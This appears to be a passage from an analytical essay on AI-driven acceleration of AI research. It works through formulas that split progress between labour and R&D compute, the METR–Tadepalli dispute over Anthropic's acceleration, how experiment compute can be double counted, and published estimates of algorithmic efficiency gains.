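Doubling labour then makes overall progress 1.31 times as fast, and doubling R&D compute makes it 1.24 times as fast. *My picture of the present in AI* uses similar reasoning. It estimated in April 2026 that AI had made engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic 1.6 times as fast but overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. If all labour became 1.6 times as fast, the formula would give overall progress 1.2 times as fast, and engineering is only part of the labour.

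The formula can also be used to find how much labour a given speed-up requires. For overall progress to go twice as fast, algorithmic progress has to go 2.5 times as fast, which takes 5.3 times the labour if R&D compute stays on its old path. With the other two pairs of exponents, it takes 3.7 or 21 times the labour. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) gives labour and compute equal weight and gets 4 to 9 times, but suggests that the figure may now be about 10 because researchers use up the easy ideas sooner when they work faster. Redwood Research estimates that the model of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, gives a figure of around 8.

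These calculations assume that R&D compute does not speed up as well. If it rose to 2.5 times its old path, 2.5 times the labour would be enough.

### The dispute over Anthropic's acceleration

That assumption is central to a dispute about METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks on the assessment, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute and headcount. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, that score had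 been rising 1.9 times as fast as in the earlier period (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), or 1.4 times as fast when other developers' models were included.

METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was also confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. Outsiders cannot check the 80% figure because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

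Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, replied that ruling out training compute does not rule out compute for experiments. Researchers who work faster have more ideas to test, so Anthropic would have had a strong incentive to give them more compute. If AI makes researchers K times as productive and the company also raises R&D compute K times, Greenblatt's formula gives:

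K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K

On a logarithmic scale, labour contributes 55% of the gain and compute 45%. Tadepalli takes METR's 80% as the joint effect of AI and R&D compute and applies this split to it, which attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI, 36% to R&D compute and 20% to other causes. *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (Barlark, 2026), an AI-written summary of the post, gives this breakdown, and the arithmetic is easy to confirm. If AI and R&D compute explained all of the acceleration, AI's share would be 55% instead of less than half.

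Part of the disagreement may be about accounting. Suppose labour and R&D compute both double, so that research goes twice as fast. AI's share of the gain depends on the comparison:

| Comparison | AI's share of the gain |
|---|---|
| Add AI first, with compute unchanged | 46% |
| Split the gain on a logarithmic scale | 55% |
| Add AI last, after compute has doubled | 63% |
| Remove AI and the compute that the company added because of it | 100% |

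METR may have had the last comparison in mind, a charitable reading that Barlark attributes to Tadepalli. If so, METR and Tadepalli could agree on everything that happened at Anthropic. The distinction still matters for policy, because predicting whether a cap on R&D compute would slow progress requires knowing the effect of compute on its own, regardless of why the company bought it.

Anthropic's R&D compute was already growing before October 2025, and that growth helped produce the earlier rate of progress, so compute can explain an acceleration only if it grew faster than before. Tadepalli's case rests mainly on incentives and on remarks by staff, one of whom told METR that "ideas & compute" were now the only bottlenecks. Anthropic's compute expense jumped in the third quarter of 2026, but this does not settle whether R&D compute grew faster, because the expense also reflects customer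 use and higher prices. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety, which might have helped, but Anthropic dropped that check midway.

Tadepalli also assumes that each extra unit of compute costs the same. In practice, the cost may rise as a company buys more chips or takes them from training and customers. According to Barlark, Tadepalli calculates that AI's share would reach 80% only if the marginal cost rose about 2.5 times with every doubling of compute. The formula gives a similar result for the part of the acceleration that AI and R&D compute explain together. The company would raise R&D compute by only K^0.29, and labour would contribute 81% of the gain. But if 20% of the acceleration had other causes, AI's share of the whole would be about 64%.

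The exponents also matter. In a formula of this type, an efficient company divides its spending between the inputs in proportion to their exponents, so spending data could test the 55–45 split. Tadepalli argues from such data that labour's exponent is more likely below 0.55 than above it. But Epoch AI cannot separate Anthropic's staff costs from its other spending, so outsiders cannot run this test on Anthropic, the company in dispute.

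A direct estimate of labour would narrow the range. Kwa (2026), a personal analysis that others at METR disagree with, starts from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If researchers used to spend half their time on code and AI helped with nothing else, their output rose by the square root of 8, or 2.83 times. That makes algorithmic progress 1.77 times as fast under Greenblatt's formula. Algorithmic progress would have to be 2.5 times as fast to double overall progress, which would require R&D compute to be 2.2 times the level on its old path. AI would then account for 62% of the gain in algorithmic progress on a logarithmic scale, which lies between the two sides' figures.

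That estimate could be too high or too low. Kwa notes that AI may write longer code for the same function, or code of little use, which would lower the figure, while help with tasks other than coding would raise it. Cotra cites informal reports by Anthropic staff of a 12-fold speed-up. If those reports were accurate, labour alone would make algorithmic progress 3.9 times as fast, and there would be no gap for extra compute to fill.

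The answer also affects forecasts of what happens once AI can do all the research. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that a doubling of speed from more labour rules out the strongest claims that a compute shortage will hold research back, though one could still appear later. The argument is weaker if R&D compute rose along with labour, because then Anthropic's experience does not show how much labour alone can increase speed.

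### Counting experiments twice

Double counting can occur with experiments of every kind, not just architecture search. It arises when a forecaster calculates effective compute (training compute times the gain in algorithmic efficiency) from a total that includes the experiments' compute.

Suppose the example model's search and trial runs made its training 1.5 times as efficient. Its effective compute is the final-run total times 1.5:

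6.51 × 10^24 × 1.5 ≈ 9.8 × 10^24 FLOP

A forecaster who started from the development total of 2.207 × 10^25 FLOP would get 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 3.4 times too high. Using development totals can also give the wrong growth rate. If compute for final runs grows fourfold a year, development totals grow sixfold and efficiency grows threefold, effective compute grows 12-fold, but a forecaster who used development totals would get 18-fold.

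Forecasts of research speed can contain a subtler version of this error. Kwa calculates that tripling R&D compute every year multiplies total research input by 3^0.45, or about 1.6, each year. A forecaster who extrapolates the past rate of algorithmic progress and then speeds it up by this factor counts some growth twice, because R&D compute was also growing during the years that produced the past rate. Cotra explains that this growth helped offset the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. A faster rate is therefore justified only if R&D compute grows faster than its old trend.

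Generated data can cause the same problem. If a teacher model generates better training text, the student model needs less compute to reach a given score, and the saving looks like algorithmic progress. Including the teacher's inference in the total counts the teacher's contribution as compute.

A forecaster can avoid these errors as follows.

1. Use final-run totals for the growth of training compute, and keep experiments out of them.
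2. Either extrapolate algorithmic efficiency from its past trend or calculate it from labour and R&D compute. Do not add the two results.
3. When calculating it, take final runs out of R&D compute, since they already have their own term.
4. Give generated data one place. If the teacher's inference is in the compute total, measure efficiency with that inference included.
5. Check that the efficiency estimate and the compute totals cover the same stages. If the totals stop at pre-training, gains from reinforcement learning will look like better algorithms.

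### Estimates of algorithmic progress

Published rates differ by more than a factor of three, partly because they measure different things:

| What the estimate covers | Efficiency gain per year | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers as good as AlexNet, 2012–2019 | 1.7 times | Searches and trial runs, and any ability AlexNet lacked |
| Language models' prediction of text, 2012–2023 | 2.8 times | Experiments and most gains from post-training |
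| Language models across many benchmarks, to 2025 | About 6 times | Experiments and the extra inference that some models use per question |

The second rate comes from a 2024 estimate by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues that the compute needed for a given quality of prediction halves about every eight months. The third comes from the common scale for benchmarks that Ho and colleagues built in 2025. They fitted this formula to 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 benchmarks:

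Score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. σ is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1, so a model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The best models gained about 0.55 units of capability a year, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. An analyst can use a scale like this to estimate how fast training becomes more efficient, by comparing the training compute of models that reached the same capability at different dates.

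The scale includes reasoning models at their high-effort settings, such as o3-high and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 64,000 tokens of thinking. Part of their score comes from the compute used to answer each question, which their training totals don't include. Some of the sixfold rate may therefore come from shifting compute from training to inference.

The estimates are very uncertain even under a single definition. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* says that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change certain estimates by almost a factor of ten. It also says that most of the measured gain may come from better data, and much of it from a few changes that help more at larger scale. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives the example of multi-query attention, which saves memory. Researchers tested it mainly on small models in 2019 and saw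 little benefit, but it became important as models grew. Because the gain from such a change depends on the size of the final training run, forecasters cannot assume that efficiency would keep improving at the same rate if training runs stopped growing.

These rates are also a check on Greenblatt's assumption that algorithms account for two-thirds of progress. When training compute grows fivefold a year, as it did in the largest runs for some time after GPT-4, a sixfold efficiency gain makes up 53% of the growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale, and a 2.8-fold gain makes up 39%. A sixfold gain would make up two-thirds only if training compute grew about 2.4-fold a year. With a share of 39%, doubling researchers' speed would make overall progress 1.18 times as fast, compared with 1.31 times with a share of two-thirds.
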